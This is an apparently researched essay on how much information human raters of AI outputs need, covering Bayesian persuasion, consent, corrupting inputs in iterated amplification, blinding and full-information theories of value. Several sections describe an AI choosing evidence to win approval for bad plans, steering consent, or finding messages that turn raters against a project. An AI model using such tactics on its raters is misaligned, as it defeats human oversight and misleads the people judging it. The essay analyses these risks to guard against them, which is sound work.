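Suppose an AI proposes plans and a rater approves or rejects each one, trying to be right as often as possible. The rater knows that 30% of the plans are good but can't tell which, and so rejects every plan and is right 70% of the time. A developer then adds a test that correctly classifies 80% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. A plan that passes has a 63% chance of being good (0.24/0.38), so the rater approves only the plans that pass and is right 80% of the time. A weaker test that correctly classifies 60% of each kind wouldn't help. A plan that passes it would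 have only a 39% chance of being good, so the rater would still reject every plan and be right 70% of the time.

In general, let s be what the rater learns, a an action, and u(a, ω) the value of that action if the facts are ω. Then

$$\sum_{s} P(s)\,\max_{a} E[\,u(a,\omega) \mid s\,] \;\ge\; \max_{a} E[\,u(a,\omega)\,]$$

The left side is the average result when a rater learns s before choosing, and the right side is the result when the rater chooses without it. A rater who learns s can still make the uninformed choice, so learning s can't lower the average.

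According to the full theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their goals, exactly when adding random noise to the first can produce the second. Randomly reversing the 80% test's verdict a third of the time turns it into the 60% test, so nobody has a reason to prefer the 60% test. Many sources can't be ranked this way. For example, a test that is good at spotting dangerous plans and one that is good at spotting excellent plans are useful for different decisions.

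Real raters may not meet the theorem's conditions. Someone else may choose what they learn, some information may damage their judgement, and they may have a personal interest in the result.

### True information from someone who wants a "yes"

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must then report the full result honestly to a judge. The same example, with the same numbers, fits an AI that wants a rater to approve its plan whether or not the plan is good. The AI can choose which test to run on the plan, but it can't hide or change the result, and the rater knows how the test works. The rater starts with a 0.3 probability that the plan is good and approves it if the test raises that probability to at least 0.5.

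The AI does best with a test that passes every good plan and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, all 30 good ones pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. A plan that passes has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for approval.

| Test | Plans approved, out of 100 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Always gives the right verdict | 30 | 100 |
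| Chosen to win approval | 60 | 70 |

The rater approves 60% of the plans while knowing that 70% are bad and that the AI chose the test to win approval. Half of these approvals are mistakes, but a developer who audited only the rejections would find none, because every rejected plan is bad.

The rater does exactly as well as with no test, so Blackwell's theorem still holds, but all the benefit of the test goes to the AI. A rater who doesn't know how the test works can do much worse. If the rater trusts whatever test the AI uses, the AI can choose one that passes everything, and the rater will be right only 30% of the time.

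The rater could do better by refusing to look at weak evidence. Suppose the rater rejects any plan that doesn't come with a fully accurate test. The AI can then get 30 approvals with such a test and none without it, so it will choose the accurate test and the rater will always be right. This works only if the AI expects the rater to keep to the rule, even when a weaker test suggests a plan is probably good. A developer could enforce the rule by choosing the tests, or by not showing raters evidence that the AI selected. Blackwell's decision-maker doesn't need such a rule, because nobody is adjusting the evidence in response.

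Demanding more certainty also helps. If the rater approves a plan only when the probability that it deserves approval is above t, the AI can win approval for at most 0.3/t of its plans. With t at 0.9, the limit is 33%, slightly more than the 30% that deserve it. But a rater this strict would also reject every plan that passed the honest 80% test.

The form of the rating matters too. A rater who can only approve or reject switches to approval when their probability that the plan is good reaches 0.5, and the AI exploits that threshold. If the AI's reward is instead the probability the rater reports, it averages 0.3 whatever test the AI chooses, because a rational rater's beliefs after a test must average out to their belief before it. The AI then gains nothing by persuading the rater, but it also has no reason to inform them.

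Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best for the persuader when its payoff is a convex (upward-curving) function of the other person's belief. For example, a reward equal to the square of the reported probability would average 0.09 with no test, 0.15 with the test chosen to win approval, and 0.30 with a fully accurate test. Developers could in theory use such a reward to make an AI prefer complete evidence. This would be a poor idea if the AI could also lie, because the reward would be especially high for false certainty.

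An AI may not know what its raters believe before they evaluate its plans. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only how often the court convicts, for example 40% of the time. A rater's approval rate leaves similar uncertainty. If a rater approves any plan they think is at least 50% likely to be good, and this leads them to approve 40% of plans, the share of good plans could be as low as 20%. In that case, half of the approved plans and none of the rejected ones are good. The share could also be almost 70%, if all of the approved plans and nearly half of the rejected ones are good. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't narrow this range.

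True information can also mislead a rater whose starting beliefs are wrong. With the odds and values used earlier for the antidepressant question, answer A (stop now) is worth 4.0 and answer B (reduce the dose slowly) is worth 5.2. Suppose a rater is too optimistic about both, putting A at 7 and B at 8. An accurate account of the side effects during a slow reduction lowers the rater's estimate of B to 5.2. The rater's estimate of A is still 7, so the rater switches to A, the worse answer. The theorem allows this because it concerns the average over everything the rater thought possible. An AI that knew the rater's mistakes could choose a true fact that leads the rater to the worse answer.

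### Consent that an AI can steer

The wording and order of questions can also affect people's answers, especially if they have no settled view. This is a problem for the idea that an AI can stay safe by explaining the options and asking people what they want.

Rohin Shah, who led Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its safety plans, had earlier defended a version of this idea in online discussions with the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Shah's model is a well-motivated personal assistant that tells a person about the choices, gives true and useful information about their consequences, and follows the person's decision. If the assistant can predict the person perfectly and sees that the person's answer depends on the order of the questions, it asks how the person would like to be asked. If that doesn't settle the matter, it picks an option at random or takes an average.

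Armstrong describes this as a scaled-up form of informed consent, and argues that the procedure adds little protection unless the AI already wants to help. A hostile AI could follow the rules while using all its abilities to defeat their purpose. If it can choose how to present the options, it may be able to get a person to agree to almost anything. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI explains a proposal in a video. The video looks ordinary and a transcript would show nothing wrong, but its colours hypnotise the particular person watching.

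Steering of this kind would also corrupt what the AI learns about people's values. *The overfitting utility problem for value learning AIs* gives a deliberately extreme example, in which people answer "Cake" to a dull question and "Death" to a seductive one. An AI that assumes people are rational can conclude that they want cake when it asks dull questions and death when it asks seductive ones. That conclusion fits the answers perfectly, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

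According to Armstrong, even a well-meaning AI needs to know a lot about human values to ask good questions. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters if a cat is between the AI and the wall. A rule could require the AI to ask how it should put a question whenever it is able to get any answer it chooses. But an AI with this power from the start would have to do this for every trivial decision.

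Shah replied that people can help one another without a complete theory of each other's values. Shah thought a person could even help an alien without making catastrophic mistakes, by being very cautious until they had learned how the alien thinks. Armstrong doubted that a person could learn how a sufficiently strange alien thinks. They agreed that an AI doesn't need to know every human value, but disagreed about how much it must know before its questions are fair.

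Shah's standard seems workable for a chatbot that explains antidepressant options to one person. Developers could present the options in several ways to different people and check whether their answers change. Armstrong's objection is harder to answer when an AI can predict people much better than anyone checking its questions can.

Some proposals restrict the persuader instead of relying on better explanations. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* calls on the United States to ban persuasive AI from obtaining consent for medical research. *Consent across power differentials* argues that informing someone and getting their agreement once isn't enough when the other party has much more power. The weaker party also needs ways to object later, to change their mind, and to act on things they couldn't have anticipated. This suggests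 letting raters withdraw an approval after time away from the AI's arguments.

### Inputs that could corrupt a rater

Paul Christiano has considered a more extreme danger, that some messages might make a rater stop trying to do the job properly. It arises in his proposal for building capable AI systems out of many human judgements. A person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants. Developers train a new AI to give the same answers as the group, and the person then uses copies of it as assistants for harder questions. Developers repeat this many times, so one corrupted judgement could spread to later systems.

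Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* uses "attack" for a message that leads a person to act harmfully, such as a clever argument that might persuade someone to sabotage the project. Adding people protects against random lapses, such as a destructive urge that strikes a person one day in a million, because several people are unlikely to have it at once. It doesn't protect against an attack that works every time, because ten copies of the same person who read the same argument would all be persuaded.

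*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two ways of running the process. A *high-bandwidth rater* has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much of the material as time allows. A *low-bandwidth rater* can look only at inputs from a limited set, including the answers that assistants return. This rater can pass larger pieces of information to others but cannot look at them.

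Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ (100 million) possible inputs would probably be free of attacks and that a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't be, and was unsure about sizes in between. Saunders estimated what a rater could see with input sets of these sizes.

| Type of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
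| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical text can safely be longer than an arbitrary phrase because most combinations of words never occur in it. But at the size Christiano considered safe, a rater still couldn't read the whole antidepressant question at once, let alone either answer.

The lower guess rests partly on what people could test. Someone who wrote a new input every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce about 2 million. Christiano expected people looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. At 50 times the random rate, ten people could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random inputs in about a year. Even at 1,000 times, a search equivalent to 10³⁰ random inputs would take them about 5 × 10²⁰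 years. Christiano would be surprised if the smaller search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but this is an intuition, not an experimental result.

The method also needs a way to turn long questions into short ones. Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it when picking questions at random:

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

μ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q. Someone might ask "When did this event happen?" to work out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it followed from the Spanish flu. Because many larger questions lead to it, it is more likely to come up than any one of them, and so less complex. If people split each question into 16 parts, the parts get simpler as long as someone who sees one part has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. The hope is that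 questions become too simple to contain an attack before they become too simple to divide further. Christiano doubted that this was the right definition of complexity and expected that someone could improve on it.

### What a low-bandwidth rater loses

People can do many things that they can't explain. A translator who learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence, but may not be able to break that skill into steps for people who each see only two words. Christiano accepts that translation would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might be unable to translate any French and only able to suggest a dictionary. It would then have to learn to use outside help safely, including human translators.

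Saunders concludes that people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and that an AI trained this way would learn that method rather than really learn to reason from people. Since the set of inputs is limited, developers could record a person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. At 30 seconds per response, 100 million entries would take about 400 years of full-time work, which a large company could divide among its staff. Any doubt that many copies of such a table could judge medical advice therefore applies to low-bandwidth raters too.

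Low-bandwidth raters would also probably miss what an answer leaves out, as people can when they check it sentence by sentence. They would struggle to judge the warmth of answer A and the stiffness of answer B in pieces, because both qualities come from the whole text.

Dividing a task can also introduce new dangers. Christiano and Saunders both warn against splitting "What does the user want the AI to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best by those values?", though the split seems natural. If the first answer is slightly wrong, the second step searches for whatever action scores best by the wrong values. A high-bandwidth rater might notice that the chosen action was absurd, but people using low-bandwidth raters need to understand such dangers before they start.

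Raters who lack information might still reach the right answer, though in a very different way from those who have it. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters argue about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports that with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Three informal rounds don't show that the same would work for judging tone or tact.

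Researchers have proposed other ways to deal with corrupting inputs. Saunders suggests that developers could use high-bandwidth raters for a limited time and on limited tasks while they look for something safer. Christiano has discussed leaving the rater exposed and instead training the final AI to behave well even in the worst cases. Another researcher thought low-bandwidth raters were unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out strange inputs before anyone saw them. If high-bandwidth raters lack the ability to do a task, low-bandwidth raters will too, so Saunders considers experiments with high-bandwidth raters useful whichever kind developers end up using.

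Filtering is difficult when the suspicious input is an argument. In a discussion with Shah, Wei Dai imagined a friend sending him a new moral argument after possibly being manipulated by a hostile AI. Anyone who reads such messages risks being misled, but refusing to read them means losing touch with everyone else's thinking. Shah suggested that the person's own AI could point out that the message was one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai answered that those might be just as persuasive and just as wrong. They also disagreed about the size of the risk. Shah estimated, in admittedly very rough numbers, that AI persuasion was about 100 times less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a failure to align AI with its users' intentions. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5.

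For ordinary chatbot answers in 2026, low-bandwidth rating would probably do more harm than good. Raters need to read whole answers to judge them, and the documented failures involve raters missing errors rather than turning against their employers. The case for it would be stronger if an AI could search through millions of messages for one that would persuade a particular person.

### Choosing rules without knowing who benefits

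In Blackwell's theorem, success is measured by the decision-maker's own goals. A rater with a stake in the outcome can use extra information to make a decision that is better for them but worse for everyone else. To remove this temptation, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what their own place in it will be.

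Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea on principles for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different quality, with an AI that could help some of them. The other three members were really bots. Participants chose whether the AI should help the worst-off members or maximize the total harvest by helping members who already had good fields. Some knew which field they had when they chose, and others found out afterwards.

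The table shows how much the veil raised the odds that participants would choose to help the worst-off.

| Study | Participants recruited | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 239 | 9.3 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| Real-time game with moving characters | 891 | 2.2 |
| Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear effect |

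An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into about 72% in favour of helping the worst-off. The first study's much larger estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now have gained by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Choosing behind the veil didn't make people more likely to stick with maximising the harvest. Among those who had chosen that principle and now had a reason to switch, 29% kept it if they had chosen behind the veil and 33% if they had known their field. The extra round was hypothetical, so people lost nothing real by sticking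 to their principle.

Participants' reasons suggest that caution alone doesn't explain the veil's effect. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk and 2.5% for how liberal or conservative they were. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been describing their choice instead of what led to it.

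The veil hid only which field each participant had. Participants still knew how the fields differed and what each principle would do. In the study with bare labels, they saw each principle's results as a bar chart, without descriptions such as "most disadvantaged", and the veil's effect on their choices wasn't statistically clear. Weidinger and colleagues think the descriptions prompt moral reasoning. The study was too small to rule out an effect, but it suggests that people choosing impartially may need more explanation of the options, even as they are told less about themselves.

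These results don't show that helping the worst-off is the right principle for an AI. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that people behind the veil would maximise the total. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, and earlier experiments had found support for mixed ones, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the rest.

Developers would also find it hard to put real raters behind a veil. A researcher can assign someone a field after they choose, but a person who takes antidepressants can't forget it while rating advice about them. Excluding that person might remove a bias, but it would also remove first-hand knowledge of side effects. The veil is more practical for rules whose effects nobody can predict yet, such as how an AI should divide its time among users when demand is high. Developers could ask raters to choose the rule before anyone knows which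 users will have to wait.

### Hiding authors and other raters' votes

Institutions often hide information they consider distracting. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) discusses orchestras that increased the share of women they hired by having musicians audition behind a screen, and scientific journals that hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other. Raters could similarly compare two answers without knowing which company's model wrote them, or whether a person did. Asking raters to disregard the author may not be enough, just as it probably isn't enough to ask them to ignore luck.

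It may also help to hide other raters' verdicts until each rater has given their own. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, though the unanimous vote looks more convincing. Hertwig and colleagues describe a related experiment. People who saw an adviser's estimate before making their own moved towards it, then took the agreement as a sign that the adviser was right. People who made their own estimate first had less confidence in the adviser.

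Raters may eventually benefit from seeing what others think. In one study of a route-planning puzzle, groups did better when members saw each other's solutions every third round than when they saw them all the time. They could borrow good ideas but still had time to find their own. This suggests collecting raters' independent verdicts first, then showing each rater the others' reasons and recording any changes separately.

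Developers can also hide raters' own earlier judgements from them. Averaging one person's repeated judgements improves accuracy if the person doesn't remember the previous ones. Researchers had some success with this in a medical task when they rotated an image 180 degrees before showing it again, probably because people were less likely to recognise it. A developer could swap the order of two answers and ask again a week later.

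Hiding a fact doesn't always remove its influence. Hertwig and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm that didn't use patients' race but estimated their needs from past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Raters might likewise recognise a company's model from its style even when its name is hidden, so developers would need to check for this.

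Blinding can also remove information that raters need. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex overestimates the risk for women. Similarly, a rater who doesn't know which agent wrote a blank log can't use that agent's history of reporting errors to interpret it.

| What developers could hide | Why | When raters need it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answer | Reputation may affect the rating | When the rater can't see all the work and must rely on the author's record |
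| Other raters' verdicts | Raters may copy them | After giving their own verdict |
| How the rater would be affected | Raters may favour themselves | When developers want to know what affected people prefer |
| Evidence chosen by the AI | The AI may select it to win approval | After someone independent has checked what it left out |

The same fact can be useful at one stage and harmful at another. American courts generally don't let a jury use a defendant's criminal record to decide guilt, but the record matters a great deal when a judge sets the sentence. Developers could likewise hide an AI's record while raters judge whether an answer is good, and show it when raters decide how much work the AI may do unsupervised.

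## Is a fully informed rater a coherent standard for values?

Some facts are better hidden from actual raters, because people copy one another, favour themselves and are misled by selected evidence. An idealised rater would have none of these weaknesses, so one possible way to define what an AI should value is by the verdict such a rater would reach if given every fact. Philosophers tried to define value in roughly this way long before anyone trained an AI, and their critics found problems beyond the practical difficulty of informing people.

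### Three ideal judges

David Hume and Adam Smith held versions of *ideal observer theory* in the eighteenth century. On this theory, calling something good means that a neutral, fully informed observer would approve of it. Roderick Firth developed a modern version in 1952. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly picture all of them, has no personal stake or strong passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth excluded moral facts because the theory would be circular if the observer already had to know what was good.

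Firth's observer judges for everyone, whereas full-information accounts concern what is good for one person and make that person the judge, once informed of the facts. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, illustrates the appeal of this approach with examples. A thirsty person no longer wants the liquid in a glass after learning that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire after learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better, apparently because of the new information.

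Richard Brandt proposed that something is good if a person would want it after "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly goes over everything that could affect the desire, using the accepted science of the day, publicly available evidence and the rules of logic. Nobody argues for any values during this process. For example, a person who wanted to stop taking an antidepressant would repeatedly picture withdrawal, relapse and life without the side effects, and then see whether they still wanted to stop.

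Peter Railton separated the person who has the information from the person whose good is in question. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates why with a labourer with little education. A fully informed version of the labourer would have learned mathematics, discovered the joy of proving theorems, and might want to work on a hard problem. That tells us little about what is good for the actual labourer. Railton's informed self therefore acts as an adviser who decides what the actual person should want, given that person's situation. Railton's own example is Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help more, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those.

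Unlike any of these judges, a rater usually judges an answer meant for someone else. A rater given every fact still wouldn't be the user's adviser, and might value caution or independence more than the user would with the same facts.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends the idea from one person to humanity. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

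This case is easy because learning where the diamond is would hardly change Fred. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know how he would design a very powerful one. He would need years of education first, and different educations could lead him to design different AIs. Some of his present wishes still apply, though. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips.

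Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The third condition does more than add facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, even if everything Fred believes about Steve is true.

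Three quantities limit how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the actual person. All three count more against bringing something about than against preventing something. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that probably justifies preventing the destruction of today's cheesecakes, but it may not justify filling people's lives with them.

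The proposal allows for people's extrapolated wishes to conflict. In a clarification that LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the parts of those wishes that cohere, and otherwise keep acceptable options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. This protects the proposal from the objection that informed people would still disagree, but it gives less guidance as their disagreement grows.

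Yudkowsky also warns people against using this reasoning on one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that. By the same rule, a developer should not overrule raters who know the facts and still disagree.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers a more modest version, in which an AI does what its user would want if the user were rational and informed. These *informed preferences* are one of six possible targets for AI, alongside instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, interests and values. Following informed preferences would avoid many errors that come from missing facts and poor reasoning, but developers can't observe them directly. They have to correct the preferences people show, and decide what counts as a correction.

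Information also doesn't remove harmful aims. Gabriel cites Hume's view that someone can have every fact, reason well about how to get what they want, and still want to hurt themselves or others. Other philosophers hold that a truly rational person wouldn't have such aims, but they disagree about which aims are irrational. Gabriel prefers principles that combine people's wishes with limits on harm, chosen by a fair process that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. Four years later, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers still relied heavily on people's choices, despite an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

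### Why correct a desire at all?

The philosopher David Enoch has questioned whether theories of this kind can justify adding the information. We replace a watch's weak battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Similarly, if ignorance can make a person's desires mistaken, something other than those desires must determine what is good.

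The same dilemma applies to raters. If their judgements define a good answer, it is unclear how the raters who chose answer A about the antidepressant could have been wrong.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of a careful ice-cream test. The testers have people cleanse their palates between flavours, make sure the tasters are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps improve the test even though nobody has decided in advance which flavour a person ought to like best. They work by giving people an accurate impression of the options. Without it, a person wants an option as they falsely imagine it, not as it is.

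This seems right for many of raters' mistakes. A rater who thinks withdrawal means feeling slightly off for a day or two has approved of something other than what answer A may lead to. But Sobel's reply justifies only information that shows what the options are like, which is much less than every fact. It also assumes that a person can get an accurate impression of all the options, which Sobel had argued in 1994 may be impossible when the options are whole lives.

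### Can one person know every life?

The 1994 argument has roughly three premises:

1. The informed judge must be able to compare all the lives open to a person.
2. To compare lives properly, the judge must know what each is like for the person living it.
3. Having some experiences makes it impossible to know others as a different person would have them.

If all three are true, no single judge can make the comparison. Sobel illustrates the third premise with first kisses. Someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. The order of learning therefore matters, because a judge who works through every life in turn will be changed by the earlier ones and unable to experience the later ones as the people living them would.

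Perhaps the judge could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. The judge would then remember how each life seemed from the inside, but also how the other lives seemed from there. The invented scores below illustrate the problem for a judge who has lived both a religious and a secular life.

| Remembered standpoint | Score for the religious life | Score for the secular life |
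|---|---|---|
| From within the religious life | 9 | 2 |
| From within the secular life | 3 | 8 |

If both standpoints count equally, the religious life wins by 6 to 5. If the secular standpoint gets more than about 58% of the weight, the secular life wins. The judge's memories of the two lives don't determine the weights.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar argument about the judge's character. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. Rosati thinks a judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they would have no character left on which to base a preference. Norlin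 answers that Rosati has shown only that such a judge is hard to imagine.

The second premise looks too strong. Nobody needs to live two lives to know that one with constant severe pain is worse than an otherwise similar life without it. A judge who only remembers a first kiss will understand it imperfectly, but may still know enough for most comparisons. So the argument is good evidence against a complete and exact ranking of lives, but much weaker evidence that no two lives can be ranked.

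Raters rarely need the complete ranking. To choose between answers A and B, a rater needs to understand only what a few months of dizziness, side effects or relief would be like. The objection matters more when someone asks an AI whether to join a religious order or have a child, because the decision may change what that person cares about.

### Does the informed person still speak for the original?

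Rosati's second argument assumes, for the sake of argument, that a fully informed judge could exist. Rosati claims that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. But understanding every option may require feelings that the person lacks, and the person may then have no reason to care what their informed self wants.

In Norlin's example, a person freely points out friends' faults. The informed self needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and so might advise the person to stop. But someone without empathy may be unmoved by this advice. They might compare themselves to a person who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

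One reply is to reject the first claim. Sarch (2010) concludes that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to a related complaint, that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts personal ideals among those motives. On this view, someone who lacks empathy but wishes they were more considerate has a reason to listen to the empathetic adviser, though someone without that wish may not.

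Railton's version partly avoids the problem, because the adviser can recommend things that suit the actual person rather than the adviser. Shemmer asks what standard the adviser uses to choose these recommendations. An adviser might want leisure for themselves and hard work for the actual person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would rule this out, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer instead considers requiring that the advice be reasonable and that someone the actual person has reason to trust could, in principle, see why it makes sense.

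This circularity is a serious fault in a definition of well-being, but it is less serious for a developer, who can ask raters to care about users without defining what is good for them. The developer then can't claim that information alone produced the verdict, because the instruction to care also influenced it.

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) presents a trilemma. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang supposes that listening to music is good for David in itself, and asks how anyone could tell that an informed David would want him to go.

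- **We can't tell.** The account then rests on David's own unexplained view of what is good for him, and so may be circular.
- **We can tell from what David is like now.** What is good for him then depends on his present state of mind, although Railton wanted it to be independent of his opinions.
- **We can tell from what he would be like if informed.** But if the actual David feels nothing for music, it is unclear why he should care.

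The first two horns are weaker than the third. The definition can be clear even though we may be unable to work out what an informed David would want, just as we can define the tallest tree in a forest without knowing which it is. A taste for music is a fact about David's mind, but he could have it without knowing it, so it isn't the same as his opinion about what is good for him. The third horn is close to Rosati's argument. Railton could answer that an adviser who knew that David would get nothing from the festival wouldn't recommend it. If David would come to love music once he heard it, the festival seems like a good suggestion even though he feels nothing now. Zhuang concludes only that Railton's account in its current form doesn't explain how plain facts can give David a reason to act.

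### The same facts, different verdicts

Even if the informed judge is clearly the same person, there may be no single answer to what that person would want given all the facts. Velleman argues against Brandt that people can represent the same facts in different ways. The answer depends on the representation if each one affects desires differently and none is the correct one.

Suppose 30% of people who stop a drug suddenly have withdrawal symptoms. A person could learn this as a percentage, as a statement that seven in ten people have no symptoms, or from films of ten patients, three of them ill. People may respond differently to each version, as the survival and mortality figures discussed earlier suggest. Presenting all three wouldn't remove the problem, because someone must still decide how often to repeat each one. Following Brandt's instruction to go over the facts vividly and repeatedly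 could even exaggerate a rare harm, if the person pictures it as often as a common one.

How the facts are presented can matter more for some questions than for others. If raters prefer the same option under every fair presentation, the choice of presentation doesn't matter for that comparison. If their preference changes with the presentation, the facts alone haven't settled the comparison.

Loeb doubts that full information can settle what is good for someone. Learning enough might take many lifetimes, and the person's desires might keep changing as they learned more. Stopping at any particular point would be arbitrary if the next fact could reverse the conclusion. Limiting the facts to the science of the day, as Brandt does, makes what is good for a person depend on the date. A drug with an undiscovered side effect could count as good for a patient one year and bad the next, though its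 effect on the patient never changed.

We could set aside the practical problem of limited time by imagining a judge with no such limit, but that judge might no longer value things as people do. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's argument that the limits a full-information account removes help shape our capacity to value. For example, someone with unlimited time would never have to give up a career to look after a sick parent, and might not understand what that sacrifice means.

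In Shemmer's example, a person's informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. Since an equally informed person could reasonably have stayed secular, it is hard to see why this preference should decide what is good for the actual person.

### Fewer facts, or several answers

Many of these objections are weaker if the idealised judge knows less. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes *ideal* preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities, from *informed* preferences, which they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. Fumagalli defends the informed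 kind, and lets the amount of information vary with the person and the choice.

This avoids the need to live every life, but someone must decide which facts are relevant. In another of Loeb's examples, a philosopher thinks of becoming a lifeguard but loses the desire after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. The pay is relevant if the philosopher cares about money, but it might be a distraction if the philosopher cares only about being near the sea. Relevance therefore depends partly on values, though people with different values can agree that many facts are relevant, such as the risk of withdrawal.

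Another reply accepts that there may be several equally good ways to inform a person. Fumagalli describes a rule that the economists Bernheim and Rangel apply to actual choices. Under this rule, one option is unambiguously better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. If their choices vary with features of the situation that don't affect their welfare, it is indeterminate which is better, unless some of the choices were demonstrable mistakes.

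We can adapt the rule to idealised raters. Let *I* be the set of acceptable ways to idealise a rater, and let v_i(x) be the score that version *i* gives to answer x. Then

$$x \text{ is better than } y \quad \text{if} \quad v_i(x) > v_i(y) \ \text{ for every } i \in I$$

The table applies this to the antidepressant question, with invented scores and a third answer, C, that urges the person to stay on the drug.

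| Idealised rater | A: stop now | B: reduce slowly | C: stay on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the leaflet in the packet | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Has a pharmacist's training | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Vividly understands what a relapse is like | 1 | 6 | 9 |

All three put A last, so a developer could train the AI against A without deciding which of them is the true standard. They disagree about B and C, so the developer could leave that comparison out of training, or have the AI explain both options and let the user decide. With equal weights, B and C both average 7, so an average would favour one of them only if the developer assumed that some raters count more than others.

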